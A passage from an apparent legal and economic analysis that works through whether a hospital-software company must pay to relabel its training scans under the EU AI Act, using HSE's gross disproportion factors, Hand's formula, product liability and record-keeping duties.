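Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the gross disproportion test in workplaces, has published figures that can be compared with the ratio of 7.5. Its nuclear inspectors started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE adds that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to consider. In this example, the remaining errors mean that each patient has a 1 in 20,000 risk of being a missed urgent case. Whether that risk is high depends on how often such a miss kills or disables someone. The company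 would have to spend up to €500,000 at a factor of 2, and up to €2.5 million at a factor of 10.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* also allows for estimates of risk being wrong by a factor of 3 or more. If the company has not used the most pessimistic estimate, exceeding the limit by less than a factor of 3 is not compelling evidence that it may skip the measure. The ratio of 7.5 is only 2.5 times a limit of 3, so at that limit the company would not have made a convincing case. At a limit of 2 it would have, because 7.5 is nearly four times as much.

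The ratio also depends on the value of a missed case. HSE's checklist values preventing a death at about £1.34 million in 2003 prices. If one missed case in ten were fatal, the average missed case would be worth over £130,000 for the deaths alone, and the second pass would cost less than three times its benefit.

The company's finances would not help it under this test. ONR, Britain's nuclear safety regulator, ignores whether a company can afford a measure and holds companies of every size to the same standard. But these British rules would not bind a court applying Article 10(3).

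#### The strict and lenient readings

Under the technical limit reading, the company must do the second pass because doctors are available and can find more errors. The benefit limit also requires the second pass, as long as relabelling makes the software better.

That condition may not hold. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), a comparison of ways to find wrong labels, warns that relabelling may leave errors in place or add new ones. About 186,000 of the 188,000 scans in the second pass already have the right label. If the doctors wrongly changed just 1% of these, they would add 1,860 errors while removing at most 2,000. In the first pass, the same error rate would add only 40 errors, because the software sent the doctors just 4,000 correctly labelled scans. A company could have two doctors confirm every change, but that would cost more. The second pass could therefore fail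 to improve the data, in which case even the benefit limit would not require it.

A diligent operator may consider cost, so it would probably stop after the first pass. In *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2025) describes the Act as an attempt to reconcile preventing serious harm with proportionality. But the undue burdens he mentions are on low-risk AI, so his description is of limited help to the maker of hospital software.

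#### Half a second pass

The company could relabel only some of the 188,000 remaining scans. Suppose the software can rank them by how likely they are to be mislabelled, and the top 20,000 contain half of the remaining errors. If those errors cause half of the remaining harm, relabelling the 20,000 scans costs €200,000 and prevents €125,000 of harm a year.

This smaller step costs 1.6 times its benefit, so a company subject to any of HSE's factors would have to take it. Under Hand's formula, the company could still refuse if there were only one year of use, but not if there were two. The other 168,000 scans would cost €1.68 million for the same benefit, a ratio of 13.4, which exceeds even the factor of 10. The gross disproportion test therefore gives a definite answer for each part, though it did not for the full second pass. A company under a best-efforts duty would also find it hard to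 refuse the smaller step.

### An injury from a remaining error

Suppose the company stops after the first pass, and one of the remaining errors makes the software rank a patient with a brain bleed as non-urgent. She suffers lasting damage. A negligence claim would probably fail, since the company took every precaution that was worth its cost. Under product liability law, she needs to show only that a defect harmed her, not that the company was careless.

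If she succeeds, the development risk defence will not protect the company. A doctor could have found the wrong label for €10, and the cost of the wider search is no excuse here. The company also knew from its own audit that about 2,000 errors remained, which resembles the known risk in the infected blood case.

The company has a better chance of arguing that the software was not defective. In the blood case, the Queen's Bench Division said the main issue for an irregular product might be whether the public accepts that some of the products are faulty. If the company published its rate of missed cases and could show that doctors working alone miss more, it could argue that the public accepts this risk.

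Product liability does not make the second pass worthwhile for the company. If all five patients harmed each year by the remaining errors won their claims, the company would owe about €250,000, far less than the cost of relabelling. Paying the claims or insuring against them would make more financial sense.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows how the assessment of the second pass changes if the software stays in use longer or relabelling becomes cheaper. The columns for Hand's formula and the two factors show whether the company would have to do the second pass.

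| Assumption | Cost | Harm prevented | Ratio | Hand | Factor 3 | Factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | €1.88 million | €250,000 | 7.5 | No | No | Yes |
| Three years of use | €1.88 million | €750,000 | 2.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| €1 per label | €188,000 | €250,000 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company pays for the relabelling once, but patients benefit every year. After three years of use the ratio falls to 2.5, which is below 3, so the result changes for a test that uses that factor. Discounting makes little difference, because HSE allows companies to discount future health benefits by at most 1.5% a year, which reduces the three-year benefit from €750,000 to about €739,000. Under Hand's formula the second pass becomes worthwhile only after seven and a half years.

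A company that expects one year of use and then keeps selling the software should therefore repeat the calculation. By then it should have better figures, because the AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, according to the amended text published by the Future of Life Institute.

Below about €1.33 per scan, a second pass of labelling costs less than the harm it prevents in a year, so all the tests would require it if the labels were equally good. The company might reach that price by having software propose each label and doctors only confirm it. But hurried doctors may accept wrong suggestions, and a less careful second pass could add as many errors as it removes.

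**No record of the audit.** Suppose the company did everything in the original example but kept no record of its audit or its reasons for stopping. The software is just as safe, but the company is in a much weaker position wherever it has to justify its effort. Under the gross disproportion test, it must prove the disproportion, which the Coal Board failed to do in Edwards. Under the AI Act, an authority could treat the gap in the technical documentation as a breach in itself.

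The company could pay €20,000 for a new audit to show that about 1% of the labels are wrong today, but it could not show that it knew this before the sale or had compared the cost of going further with the harm to patients. The missing record does less damage in negligence, where the claimant still has to prove carelessness, and the development risk defence fails with or without it. The company also needs its records for a long time. Under the European Union's product liability directive, a patient has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right normally expires only after ten years, when the people who ran the audit may have left.
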